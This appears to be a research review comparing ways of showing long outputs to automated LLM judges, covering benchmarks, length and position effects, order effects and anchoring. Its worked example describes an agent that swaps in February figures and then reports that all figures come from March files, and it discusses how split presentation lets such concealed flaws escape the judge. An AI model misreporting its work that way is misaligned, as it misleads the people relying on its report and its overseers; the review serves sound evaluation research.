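# Incremental reveal versus whole-context presentation in automated evaluation of long outputs

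## Ways to show a long output to an automated judge

An automated judge is a language model that grades, compares or looks for flaws in the output of another system, usually another language model. Companies and researchers use them because human graders are slow and expensive. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes the basic case as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the output under evaluation, C is whatever else the judge receives (the original request, grading criteria, perhaps a reference answer) and ŷ is the verdict. The verdict can be a score for one output, a preference between two or a ranking of several. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) calls these pointwise, pairwise and listwise judging.

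The formula doesn't specify how x reaches the judge. This matters little for a short answer, which fits easily into one request. Chen and colleagues list seven earlier collections of test cases for judges, with average output lengths from 94 to 446 tokens (a token is a word or part of one, the unit in which language models process text). Outputs in their own collection, LongJudgeBench, average about 9,250 tokens. AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a web browser or a file reader, can leave far longer records. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* mentions thousands of transcripts from the institute's tests, each equivalent to dozens of pages. In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) assembled 50 failed agent runs whose records have a median length of 286,000 tokens.

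An evaluator can send a long output to the judge in one request or split it into pieces. Every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can take in at once, and some outputs exceed it. Raj and colleagues also worry about saturation, where the text fits but the relevant details get lost in it. Splitting the output can hide flaws that exist only in the relation between two passages, because a judge that never receives both passages together can't detect them.

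### Three kinds of flaw in one transcript

Suppose a charity asks an agent to report what its three shops earned in March after refunds. The agent leaves the following transcript, the ordered record of its messages, actions and tool results:

1. It opens the charity's accounting note and writes down the rule: subtract refunds from takings at every shop.
2. It opens the north shop's March file (takings €8,400, refunds €400) and records €8,000.
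3. It opens the harbour shop's March file (takings €6,150, refunds €150) and records €6,500.
4. It fails to open the station shop's March file, opens February's instead and records €5,000 as a stand-in.
5. It opens last month's report to copy the layout.
6. It draws up the table: north €8,400, harbour €6,500, station €5,000, total €19,900.
7. It adds up the column again and confirms the total.
8. It sends the report: "The three shops earned €19,900 in March after refunds. All figures come from the March till files."

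Step 3 contains a local flaw, meaning a flaw that a reader can recognise from a single passage or step. The harbour shop earned €6,000, as the two numbers next to the wrong result show.

The north shop's figure is a structural flaw, meaning one that lies in the relation between parts. Step 2 gives €8,000 and step 6 gives €8,400, but the table looks plausible and adds up, so neither step is suspicious by itself. Structural flaws include contradictions like this one, bad order and omissions. Chen and colleagues write that a judge of long documents has to assess overall organisation, consistency across sections and coverage of subtopics, among other things. Omissions are hard to judge because they leave no text to point at, as Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) observe of clinical notes in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. If the agent had left one shop out of the table, every remaining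 line could still be correct.

The February figure is a concealed flaw because the final report doesn't show the problem. The charity's agent states the substitution openly in step 4, so only someone who relies on the report will miss it. A flaw can be concealed without anyone intending it. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, gives the example of a customer-service agent that refunds the correct amount without first making the required eligibility check. The customer receives the same reply as after a proper refund. A concealed flaw can also be local or structural, since "concealed" describes only what hides the flaw.

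### Five arrangements

In *whole-context presentation*, the judge receives the complete output in one request before it gives any verdict. It has all eight steps when it decides, including the bad subtraction, both figures for the north shop, and the February stand-in and the sentence that denies it. If the judge overlooks one of these, it is not because the text was missing.

*Cumulative reveal* shows the judge the output in order and asks for a judgment at each request, which contains all the earlier steps plus the next one. It is the most common form of incremental reveal, the general name for any procedure in which the judge must decide before seeing the rest. The judge first sees the harbour shop's subtraction at request 3 and the north shop's contradiction at request 6. Step 4 is harder to judge when it first appears, because a careful agent might well use February's figure temporarily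 and say so in its report, and the judge cannot know whether this agent does so until request 8. Some procedures stop at the first flaw, and under these a judge that correctly objects to step 3 never sees the table or the report.

In *isolated-segment judging*, the judge sees each piece without the others, and a rule combines the results. Inspect Scout, a tool for scanning agent transcripts, does this when a transcript is too long for the model. Meridian Labs' documentation page *Multi Agent* says the tool asks the same question about each segment independently. For yes-or-no questions the default rule is "any", so a single yes counts for the whole transcript; for numerical answers the default is the mean. If each of the charity's eight steps is a segment, the judge can catch the wrong subtraction in step 3 and object to the February figure in step 4, but it cannot tell that the report hides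 that figure. It sees the table in step 6 without step 2, and the false sentence in the step 8 report without step 4. Longer segments help only if they keep related steps together, and two segments of four steps would still separate step 2 from step 6 and step 4 from step 8.

*Narrowing by halves* works like a binary search. The judge receives the whole transcript and says which half contains the most serious mistake, then receives only that half and chooses again, until one step remains. A flaw that spans the midpoint is fully visible only in the first request, when the judge can answer only by naming a half. If it picks steps 1 to 4, it no longer sees the table and the report. If it picks steps 5 to 8, it still sees the table but not the file that contradicts it.

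A *searching judge* uses tools to open the parts it chooses and may decide when it has seen enough. You and colleagues describe a loop in which the judge takes an action such as opening a file, receives an observation, updates its state and eventually gives a verdict. Raj and colleagues give their judges read-only access to the records of a run. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds a graph of the run. The judge starts from a suspicious point on the graph and works backward, checking the raw log before it moves the blame to an earlier step. What a searching judge sees depends on its path. A judge that begins with the charity's report and decides to verify the sentence about till files will open step 4, while one that happens on step 3, finds the slip and stops will miss the other two flaws.

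The arrangements also differ in how many input tokens they use. The following counts apply the formulas in Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, to eight steps of 1,000 tokens each, ignoring the instructions that accompany every request. Whole-context presentation uses 8,000 tokens. Narrowing by halves uses 8,000 + 4,000 + 2,000 = 14,000. Cumulative reveal, read to the end, uses 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 8) = 36,000, and because the sum grows roughly with the square of the length, sixteen steps would take 136,000. Isolated segments use 8,000 in total, spread over eight requests. The total for a judge that searches the output is hard to predict. Providers often charge less for opening text repeated from one request to the next, which somewhat reduces the cost of cumulative reveal.

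### Visibility, question and revision

The way a long output is shown determines what the judge can see when it decides. The question the judge is asked and whether it may revise an earlier verdict tend to change as well.

What a judge is shown sets a hard limit on what it can detect. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, state this limit in terms of information theory: no capability inside the judge can recover from its input a distinction that the input does not carry. A judge's general knowledge can fill some gaps, since it may know that a drug dose is wrong without seeing the source, but it cannot supply specific facts such as the north shop's refunds.

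An evaluator can change the question while showing the judge the same text. In *Same evaluation, more tokens*, Domhan and Zhu (2025) show a machine translation judge an entire document and its translation but ask for the errors in one sentence at a time. The judge sees as much as in whole-context presentation, but each question is as narrow as in isolated-segment judging.

A judge that stops at the first flaw cannot revise its earlier verdicts. A milder restriction is to give the judge its earlier verdicts as settled facts. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OSWorld-Pro*, tried this while designing a judge for recordings of agents using a computer. Each request listed the subgoals the judge had assigned to earlier steps and forbade it to return to previous subgoals. Raj and colleagues instead encourage revision by using further prompts, after their judge answers, to tell it to challenge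 that answer and look for evidence it has not yet examined.

Experiments often change all three settings at once. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways of reading an agent's log as differing in how the log reaches the model. In the prompts that Zhang and colleagues published for the same three methods, the model's task differs too. In one method it names the culprit from the whole log, in another it judges whether the latest step is wrong and stops at the first yes, and in the third it chooses the half that contains the error. A difference in their scores could come from any of these changes. Mohammadi notes that a comparison of his two main judges "compares configurations", since one sees more than the other and also has different instructions. To separate the causes, he adds an experiment that combines each view with each set of instructions.

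Splitting up the text is also different from splitting up the question, though people tend to confuse the two. Decomposed grading replaces one overall question with many narrow checks, whatever text the judge receives. For the charity, the checks might include "Does the north shop's figure in the table match its file?" and "Does every figure come from a March file?" A judge with the whole transcript can answer both, but a judge that receives only the table cannot answer either. Fox and colleagues test listing facts and then checking each one, both as a series of separate requests and inside a single request. The first design that Wang and colleagues tried split both the text and the question, asking about every subgoal at every step separately.

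### Measures

For transcripts, the usual measure is step-level accuracy, the share of cases in which the judge names exactly the step that human annotators marked as the cause of the failure. A random guess among eight steps would be right 12.5% of the time. Some scores also accept answers within a few steps of the marked one. The correct answer depends on how the annotators define the cause. Zhang and colleagues mark the earliest error whose correction would have turned failure into success, which is step 3 in the charity's case. For TraceElephant, their own collection of agent logs, Chen and colleagues shift the blame to a later step if that step was supposed to catch the mistake and did not. Under that rule, the right answer becomes step 7 if the agent's design made that step responsible for checking the figures and not just the sum.

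When the task is to flag flawed outputs, recall is the share of flawed items that the judge flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs or steps that the judge reports as flawed. F1 can mislead because it depends on how common flaws are in the test. In a set like Mohammadi's, where 300 of 400 runs contain a fault, a judge that flags everything has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.75 and an F1 of about 0.86. If only 20 of the 400 were faulty, the same judge would have an F1 of about 0.10. Its false-alarm rate is 100% in both cases. Macro-F1, which Wang and colleagues use, averages the F1 of each possible label, so rare labels count as much as common ones. Domhan and Zhu compute F1 over characters to measure how much the passages marked by the judge overlap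 with those marked by people.

Agreement with human graders can mean the share of pairs that the judge and the experts rank in the same order. LongJudgeBench uses this measure for preferences between texts, and Domhan and Zhu use a similar one for whole translation systems. When graders assign labels, raw agreement overstates how well they agree if one label dominates. Cohen's kappa corrects for this and is calculated as (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). For example, two graders who each approve 90% of steps at random will agree 82% of the time. If two graders with the same approval rates agree on 90% of steps, kappa is only 0.44.

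The last measure needs a clean twin, a copy of the flawed text without the flaw. Fox and colleagues count how often the judge scores the flawed note below its twin, with half credit for ties, so 0.5 is chance. Mohammadi subtracts the share of clean twins that the judge flags from the share of faulty runs that it flags, so zero means no discrimination. Neither number measures how a judge would do in daily use, where no twin exists, so Fox and colleagues also report how often it flags single notes, always beside its false-alarm rate. Twins do show when a judge catches flawed texts only because it flags texts indiscriminately. Suppose the charity's transcript has a twin in which the station shop's March file opens normally and shows €5,000. The two final reports are identical, so a judge that receives only the report would average 0.5 on the scale of Fox and colleagues and zero on Mohammadi's,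 however many faulty runs it flags.

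## LongJudgeBench: how length and position affect a judge that sees everything

Evaluators split outputs before judging them mainly because they believe judges handle long inputs badly. LongJudgeBench is useful for testing this belief because its judges receive every output whole and human experts have already judged the same outputs. Chen and colleagues assembled it from six datasets, with 1,944 judging tasks in all.

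Two of the datasets consist of research reports by AI systems. For DeepResearch Bench, three experts scored 200 Chinese reports on comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability. For RealDeepResearch, which Chen and colleagues built, annotators scored 640 Chinese and English documents on logical structure, presentation and bias. For each of 41 computer science topics, SurGE has four literature surveys, which experts ranked once for structure and once for content. WritingPreferenceBench contains pairs of creative texts, and MA contains pairs of medical reviews. VerifyBench contains long stretches of model reasoning that end in a right or wrong answer.

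The judges are seven models, one of which ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Each ran in four settings: with only the task and the output, with added grading criteria (a rubric), with added reference material such as a model answer, and with both. That makes 32 configurations.

For most of the datasets, Chen and colleagues convert any scores into preferences, then measure accuracy as the share of pairs on which the judge agrees with the experts. Suppose experts score three reports 8, 6 and 5, and a judge scores them 9, 9 and 7. The judge agrees with the experts that the third report is worse than the other two, but ties the first two, so its accuracy is 2/3. A tie counts as correct only if the experts also tie the two reports. For VerifyBench, accuracy is the share of answers that the judge labels correctly.

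The best configuration, Qwen3-Max with references, scored 0.674, excluding creative writing, for which no suitable references exist. The mean over all 32 configurations was 0.564, compared with about 0.5 for a judge that picks winners at random. References raised the mean from 0.533 to 0.587. Much of that gain came from VerifyBench, where accuracy rose from 0.55 to 0.82 because the judge could compare outputs with a reference answer. Adding a rubric to the references didn't improve the results further on average.

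### Length of the output

To study the effect of length, Chen and colleagues tested four of the stronger judges (Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6) without rubrics or references. They sorted each dataset by output length, using the average length of the two outputs where the judge compares a pair, and split it into four equal groups. Accuracy fell from the shortest group to the longest on three of the six datasets, fairly consistently across the four judges, but not on the other three.

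| Dataset | Mean length in tokens | Mean accuracy, all configurations | Accuracy as outputs get longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerifyBench | 3,053 | 0.67 | falls |
| WritingPreferenceBench | 3,509 | 0.58 | does not fall; rises for some judges |
| MA | 4,764 | 0.50 | no clear pattern |
| RealDeepResearch | 10,131 | 0.45 | falls |
| DeepResearch Bench | 18,013 | 0.65 | highest around the second group |
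| SurGE | 28,758 | 0.56 for structure, 0.54 for content | falls |

Length seems to matter less than what the judge has to assess. The two sets of research reports have almost the same median length, about 9,600 tokens, but mean accuracy on them differs by 20 points. RealDeepResearch keeps the tables, figures and layout of real documents, and its experts graded different qualities from those graded in the other set.

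Even the three declines may not be effects of length. In SurGE, each topic has a human-written survey of about 23,000 tokens on average, two from elaborate automated systems (47,000 and 42,000) and one from a simple baseline system (2,000). The shortest pairs therefore tend to compare the baseline with a better-developed survey, while the longest compare the two elaborate systems, which may well be harder to judge between at any length. In VerifyBench, harder problems probably have longer reasoning. A cleaner test would keep the flaw fixed and vary the amount of sound text around it.

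Chen and colleagues also describe a case in which a long answer misled the judge. A user asked how to simulate an external electric field in Gaussian, a computational chemistry program, for a catalyst whose molecular orientation was uncertain. The answer of about 12,000 tokens covered the program's syntax at length and discussed a second program, but spent only a few sentences on the uncertain orientation, which was the point of the question. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87.

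This flaw is structural, since every section could be correct and the answer would still be poor. Judging segments in isolation would make it harder to notice, because the judge could not see how little of the answer dealt with the question. In another case, a user asked about Anthropic's Streamable HTTP and received 14,000 tokens that mainly described a different streaming interface. The same judge made the same mistake and gave the answer 8.85, against a human score of 5.37. Showing the answer in smaller pieces would probably not have helped, because the judge lacked the knowledge to tell the interfaces apart. These two failures were selected, so we can't infer from them how common such failures are.

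A general preference for longer answers may contribute. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of twelve judges, found that the judges chose the longer of two responses in 64.9% of comparisons and people did in 60.2%. For overall quality, this gap was close to zero when the lengths were similar and 9.1 points when one response was at least twice as long as the other. Longer responses also differ in content, so this doesn't prove that the judges reward length itself.

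### Which candidate comes first

Position can affect a judge in two unrelated ways. One arises only when the judge compares two outputs, because it has to read one of them first. Chen and colleagues had the judge compare each pair twice, swapping the order the second time. They call a pair inconsistent if the judge picks the same position both times, because it has then chosen a different output each time.

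The inconsistency rate ranged from 10.6% (Kimi-K2.6) to 78.7% (GPT-4o-mini) on creative writing, and from 21.1% (Qwen3-32B without reasoning) to 55.6% (GPT-5.2) on medical reviews. Three of the eight judges were more consistent on medical reviews than on creative writing, although the reviews are longer on average.

A judge can be consistent without being accurate. Chen and colleagues average accuracy over both orders, so an inconsistent pair counts as half right. Assuming the judge always names a winner, we can calculate its accuracy on the consistent pairs alone. For Kimi-K2.6 on creative writing, this is about 57%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is inconsistent on 62% of pairs but right on about 72% of the others.

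When the two answers were swapped, the twelve judges in *PRIMEAPE* kept their verdict in only 64.8% of comparisons on average. They chose whichever answer came first in 15.0% of comparisons and whichever came second in 4.2%. Some current judges do far better, at least on short answers. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) swapped the answers in JudgeBench, an earlier collection of short outputs, and found that GPT-5.6 with reasoning changed 1.4% of its verdicts and Claude Opus 5.5 changed 2.6%. GPT-5.6 without reasoning changed 9.7%, and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 changed 29.3%.

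An evaluator can reduce candidate-order bias by running every comparison in both orders and averaging the results, which doubles the number of judge calls. The bias doesn't arise when a judge grades one output at a time, so it isn't a reason to split an output up.

### Where in the text the flaw lies

The other position effect comes from where the decisive passage appears in the text. It matters more when choosing between whole-context presentation and incremental reveal, because a judge that tends to overlook the middle of a long text might do better if it had to respond to each part in turn.

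"Lost in the Middle", a 2023 paper by Nelson Liu and colleagues, made the idea well known. They gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5's accuracy could drop by more than 20 points when the answer was in the middle.

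Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) examined the effect of input length. Chroma sells retrieval technology, which finds the relevant parts of a large text so that a model need not read all of it. The company therefore has a commercial interest in showing that long inputs cause trouble. Its researchers hid one sentence in a collection of essays or scientific papers and asked 18 models a question that the sentence answered. They varied the length of the surrounding text while keeping the question and the sentence fixed.

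Performance fell as the text grew, and fell faster when the question and the hidden sentence were less similar in meaning. Adding a distractor, a sentence on the same topic that doesn't quite answer the question, also lowered performance, and four distractors lowered it further. Chroma tested eleven positions for the hidden sentence and found no notable difference between them.

Li and colleagues repeated the 2023 design with newer models, using 500 questions per language, 20 documents per question and five positions for the document with the answer. In English, accuracy at the best and worst positions differed by 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4, compared with 6.8 for the small Qwen3-1.7B. Most models still did slightly worse in the middle, and the gap for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic was 6.2 points. The test was fairly easy in one respect, because Li and colleagues drew the other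 19 documents at random and few of them could have looked like plausible sources for the answer.

Other work from 2026 also gives little support for a universal dip in the middle. *Mixing Matters* (2026) found that the effect of position varies with model family and prompt layout, though all the families did better with evidence near the end. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) placed instructions at five positions in the files that tell coding agents how to behave. It detected no dip in the middle, though it could have missed a small one.

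Retrieval from very long inputs has improved quickly. One demanding test hides eight similar requests in a long conversation and asks the model to retrieve the response to a particular one. *Long Context Benchmarks* (March 2026) listed Claude Opus 4.6 at 76%, GPT-5.4 at 36.6% and Gemini 3 Pro at 24.5% on inputs at or near a million tokens. Later that year, OpenAI's Astra scored 96.3% on OpenAI's eight-needle test with inputs of 512,000 to a million tokens, according to software developer Simon Willison's blog.

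In all of these retrieval tests, the model is told what to look for, whereas a judge has to notice problems on its own. GPT-5.2, for example, was barely sensitive to position in the test by Li and colleagues, yet its mean accuracy on LongJudgeBench without rubrics or references was 0.46. Difficulty finding passages in the middle is unlikely to explain such a low score.

He, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment closer to judging in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* They planted errors in Chinese financial documents, asked models to list them and compared the results for the beginning, middle and end of the documents. Qwen3-14B scored 22.7 on errors near the beginning, 13.1 in the middle and 20.6 near the end. Six of the nine configurations did worst on the middle, but Qwen3-14B without reasoning did worst at the beginning, and GPT-3.5-turbo did best in the middle. The models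 were small or old, so these results are weak evidence about the strongest judges of late 2026.

### A long context with two answers to compare

Length can also come from material the judge needs to assess an output. *LongRM* (2025) introduced LongRewardBench, in which a long context accompanies the candidate answers. Subramanian used 243 pairs of answers with contexts of 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. One of the judges was Kev-4B, a small "decision model" that returns a probability for each option without writing text. Kev-4B could accept 216 of the pairs, and the table gives accuracy on those.

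| Judge | 4K (59 pairs) | 8K (59) | 16K (48) | 32K (41) | 64K (9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-4B | 78.0% | 59.3% | 56.2% | 56.1% | 44.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 72.9% | 76.3% | 75.0% | 58.5% | 55.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 79.7% | 71.2% | 64.6% | 73.2% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | 83.1% | 84.7% | 72.9% | 80.5% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 84.7% | 84.7% | 77.1% | 80.5% | 77.8% |

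Kev-4B loses almost 19 points between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. GPT-5.6 without reasoning averages 81% and has no steady downward trend. Model strength doesn't fully explain these differences, since Opus 5.5 is less accurate at every longer length than at 4,000 tokens. The samples are small, though. With 59 pairs, a score near 80% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, and in the 64K group one verdict changes the score by eleven points.

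These results don't apply directly to long outputs. To choose between two answers about a 32,000-token document, a judge may need to find only one passage that supports one of them. When the document is itself the output being judged, any passage could contain a flaw, and some flaws are structural.

### Do judges need shorter inputs?

Subramanian suggests retrieving or filtering the relevant passages before giving a long input to a small decision model. This works when the question indicates which passages are relevant, but a judge looking for unknown flaws doesn't know in advance where to look. There is also some evidence that length affects judges of long outputs in particular. Domhan and Zhu found that judges mark fewer errors in longer translations, and Zhang and colleagues found that judges locate the decisive mistake less often in longer agent logs.

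Judges may struggle with long outputs because of competing statements rather than the number of tokens. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026), 32,000 tokens of neutral text did not reduce the retrieval accuracy of a very small model, with 1.5 billion parameters. When statements worded like the evidence filled the same positions, accuracy fell to between 0.11 and 0.21. If larger judges behave similarly, a long report could still be difficult for them, because it is full of related statements about one subject. But removing the competing statements can also remove the flaw the judge is meant to find, as it would with the north shop's two figures in the charity's transcript.

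Longer inputs can also help. References add to what the judge must read, and on LongJudgeBench they improved mean accuracy.

Research on agents is divided on whether shorter inputs help. *You don't need long context* (2026) limited how much text an agent could keep in view and compacted its earlier work when it approached the limit. In the main experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol did as well as or better than its baseline at every limit, and Claude Opus 4.5 did worse only at the tightest one. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), by contrast, found that limiting the context made performance fall more steeply as tasks grew longer, and that the number of dependent steps mattered more than the amount of text. Neither result settles the question for judges, because an agent can often continue its work from a good summary, but a judge that reads a summary no longer sees everything it is supposed to judge.

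He and colleagues directly compared the two approaches for finding errors in financial documents. They gave models of 8 to 14 billion parameters either the whole document or one chunk at a time, and varied whether the prompt asked about all types of error or a single type. The best arrangement with whole documents had an average F1 of 30.6%, and the best with chunks had 28.9%. The gap is small, and the test favours whole documents because some of the planted errors are contradictions between distant paragraphs. Still, shorter inputs should have been especially useful for models this small.

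## Evidence given in instalments: early commitment and knowledge of the outcome

A judge that reads an output in instalments makes an initial assessment before it has all the evidence, and that assessment may affect how it interprets the rest. Presenting the whole output at once creates the opposite problem, because the outcome is already available when the judge assesses an early step. Psychologists studied both problems in people long before anyone used language models as judges.

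### The belief-adjustment model

In a 1992 paper in *Cognitive Psychology*, Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn compared two ways of asking for a judgment. In the step-by-step mode, a person gives a new judgment after every item of evidence. In the end-of-sequence mode, the person judges once, after seeing all the items. These modes roughly match incremental reveal and whole-context presentation.

Their belief-adjustment model describes how a person's belief in a claim moves with each item. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) writes the rule as

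C_k = C_{k−1} + w_k × (s(e_k) − R)

Here C_k is the belief after item k, on a scale from 0 to 1, and s(e_k) is the strength of that item when the person judges it by itself. R is the reference point against which the person compares the item. When the question is whether a single claim is true, R is 0 and strengths run from −1 to +1. If the person is fully sensitive to both favourable and unfavourable evidence, the weight w_k equals C_{k−1} for an unfavourable item and 1 − C_{k−1} for a favourable one. An unfavourable item therefore lowers a strong belief more than a weak one, and a favourable item raises it less. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993) call this a contrast or surprise effect in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*.

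Suppose the claim is "this report is sound", the reader starts at 0.5, and the report has one good passage of strength +0.6 and one bad passage of strength −0.6.

- Good then bad: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, then 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.32.
- Bad then good: 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2, then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68.

The same two passages lead to opposite verdicts depending on their order. This is a recency effect, in which later information influences the final judgment more than earlier information. In a primacy effect, earlier information has more influence.

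If the good item has strength a and the bad one −b, the two orders should produce final beliefs exactly a × b apart, whatever the starting belief. The gap is 0.36 in the example, but only 0.04 for two items of strength 0.2. If all the evidence points the same way, order makes no difference. Each favourable item removes a fixed fraction of the remaining doubt, so items of +0.6 and +0.2 raise a belief from 0.5 to 0.84 in either order.

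In the end-of-sequence mode, a person can weigh the items against each other before adjusting their belief once, so two equal and opposite items leave it at 0.5. Hogarth and Einhorn still expected primacy when the items are few and simple, because the first item tends to set the starting point. When the items are complex, they expected people to update as they read even if nobody asks them to, which produces recency. In a long series, each new item should move people less, which favours primacy in both modes. A long report is a long series of complex items, so these effects conflict and the model's prediction is unclear.

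A later variant, which *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* attributes to McKenzie and colleagues, allows R to be above zero. With R at 0.2, a favourable item of +0.1 lowers a belief of 0.5 to 0.45. If judges behave this way, a correct but thin section could reduce a report's score because the judge expected more.

### How well the model describes people

Accounting researchers took up the model early because, as *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) explains, auditors obtain and evaluate evidence in sequence. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) found recency when the evidence conflicted, and a stronger effect when the conflicting items were further apart in value. The effect persisted when participants received training meant to help with the task.

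Practice doesn't remove order effects either. In *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010), participants used a plane's route and identification to classify it as hostile or commercial, and received feedback over a series of trials. The results of three experiments generally agreed with the model. Support from tax professionals is more mixed. In *Tax Professionals Belief Revision*, Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts found that order, but not the client's preference, affected experienced professionals. The reverse was true of inexperienced ones.

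Recency alone isn't strong evidence for this particular rule. According to *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*, people who underweight their prior beliefs should also show recency, whereas an ideal Bayesian reasoner reaches the same final belief whatever the order of the evidence. People sometimes show primacy as well. *Learning about causal relations that change over time* cites the well-known finding that people judge a person more favourably when they hear the good traits first.

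The model is most convincing when people see a few conflicting items and give a judgment after each. It also leaves out how stating a verdict affects later judgments. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes a study in which students playing jurors gave a tentative verdict, which then affected their final one. A person who sticks to an earlier answer is less swayed by each new item, which works against recency. We can't tell from the human studies which tendency is stronger in a language model.

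### Models that receive a task in fragments

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested what happens when a user reveals a task bit by bit. They split 600 instructions into fragments. The instructions covered six kinds of task: writing Python functions, database queries and calls to other software, solving arithmetic problems, captioning tables and summarising documents. One arithmetic problem asks how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs, with his hourly rate in one fragment and the rate at which the snowballs melt in another.

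Fifteen models received each task in three forms: the original instruction, the fragments joined in a single message, and the fragments spread over several turns. The models kept 95.1% of their original performance on average when the fragments were joined, but performance fell by 39% when they were spread over several turns. The joined version contains the same rewording, so rewording explains little of the loss. GPT-4.1, for example, scored 93.0 on database queries with the original instruction, 86.5 with joined fragments and 46.0 over several turns.

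Most of the drop in performance came from inconsistency. A model's score in its better runs fell by 16% on average, while the gap between its better and worse runs more than doubled. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting the instruction into two parts was enough to cause the problem.

Laban and Hayashi attribute much of the loss to premature answers. The models guess the missing details, propose a complete solution and then rely on it too heavily when the real details arrive. In programming and arithmetic, conversations scored 30.9 on average when the first full answer came in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. This is a correlation, and the problems that models answered early may have differed in other ways. But even the correct programs were 27% longer when the instruction arrived in fragments, as one would expect if they contained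 leftovers from earlier attempts.

The models also favoured the beginning and end of a conversation. When they received new documents at each of eight turns, 20% of the citations in their final summaries went to documents from the last turn, compared with 8% each for the second and third turns.

Two further conditions tested whether repetition helps. In one, the user restated all the fragments in an extra final turn. In the other, every turn repeated all the earlier fragments before adding a new one. The table gives average scores on four of the tasks.

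| How the task arrives | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| Fragments joined in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Fragments over several turns | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Several turns, then everything restated | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| Every turn repeats the earlier fragments | 61.8 | 65.3 |

After the final restatement, the latest message to GPT-4o contained the whole task, as it did when the fragments were joined, yet GPT-4o scored 14 points lower. Missing information can't explain that difference. With the restatement, the conversation still contained the earlier exchange, including GPT-4o's own attempts.

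Repeating the earlier fragments at every turn resembles cumulative reveal, and it recovered only 18% of the loss for GPT-4o and 31% for GPT-4o-mini. However, cumulative reveal doesn't require including the judge's earlier answers in the prompt. If each request is independent, the last one contains exactly what a judge would receive in whole-context presentation, and the earlier answers can't influence the final one.

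The 39% loss in this experiment comes from models solving tasks, so it does not estimate how much a judge would lose. Nobody told the models that more information was coming, and the early fragments left the task unclear, so they had to guess or ask. A judge usually has its complete question from the start and waits only for the evidence, and it can answer "no flaw so far" without guessing.

Newer models still have this weakness, but to a lesser degree. Laban's team repeated the test with models from GPT-5 onward and found an average loss of 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks.

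Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, found smaller losses when they tested ten models on 750 questions that require several facts. Answer quality fell by 17% when the models relied on memory, and by 11.7% when a search system supplied documents based on the whole conversation. Restating earlier turns nearly closed the gap for some of the search systems.

Training can remove much of the problem. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), the untrained models lost at least 31%, and further training closed 75% to 100% of the gap. A judge built on a model trained this way may be less prone to early commitment.

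### Judges that see an earlier score

A direct test of order effects would show a judge the same passages in two orders and compare the final scores. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested a closely related effect, which psychologists call anchoring, by asking whether an earlier score influences a new one.

Kapetanovic and colleagues had eight models score 20 fixed texts on a scale from 0 to 5. In the baseline condition, the judge saw the task, the answer and the rubric. In the anchored condition, the prompt also described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a prior score. They drew the prior score at random from values below the pass mark of 4.0, so it contained no information about the text.

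Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores in the anchored condition. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.71, which reduced the share of texts that passed by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's average fell by 0.41, which reduced the share by 14 points. Llama-3.3-70B's average fell by only 0.03. Scores fell least for code reviews, by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.34 for factual answers.

All the prior scores were below the pass mark, so the experiment can't show whether a high one would raise the new score. The anchored prompt also changed several things at once. In a closer look at GPT-4.1, adding the anchoring information mattered much more than the exact value of the prior score. Some of the effect may therefore come from marking down any text that appears to have failed before. An incremental judge that has noted an error in step 3 could likewise mark down later steps that are sound.

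Kapetanovic and colleagues also used human-labelled industry data. A wrong earlier label prevented 48% of error corrections and changed 10% of correct judgments to the wrong label. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning to disregard the earlier information reduced the overall effect on scores, though the warning improved accuracy on the industry data.

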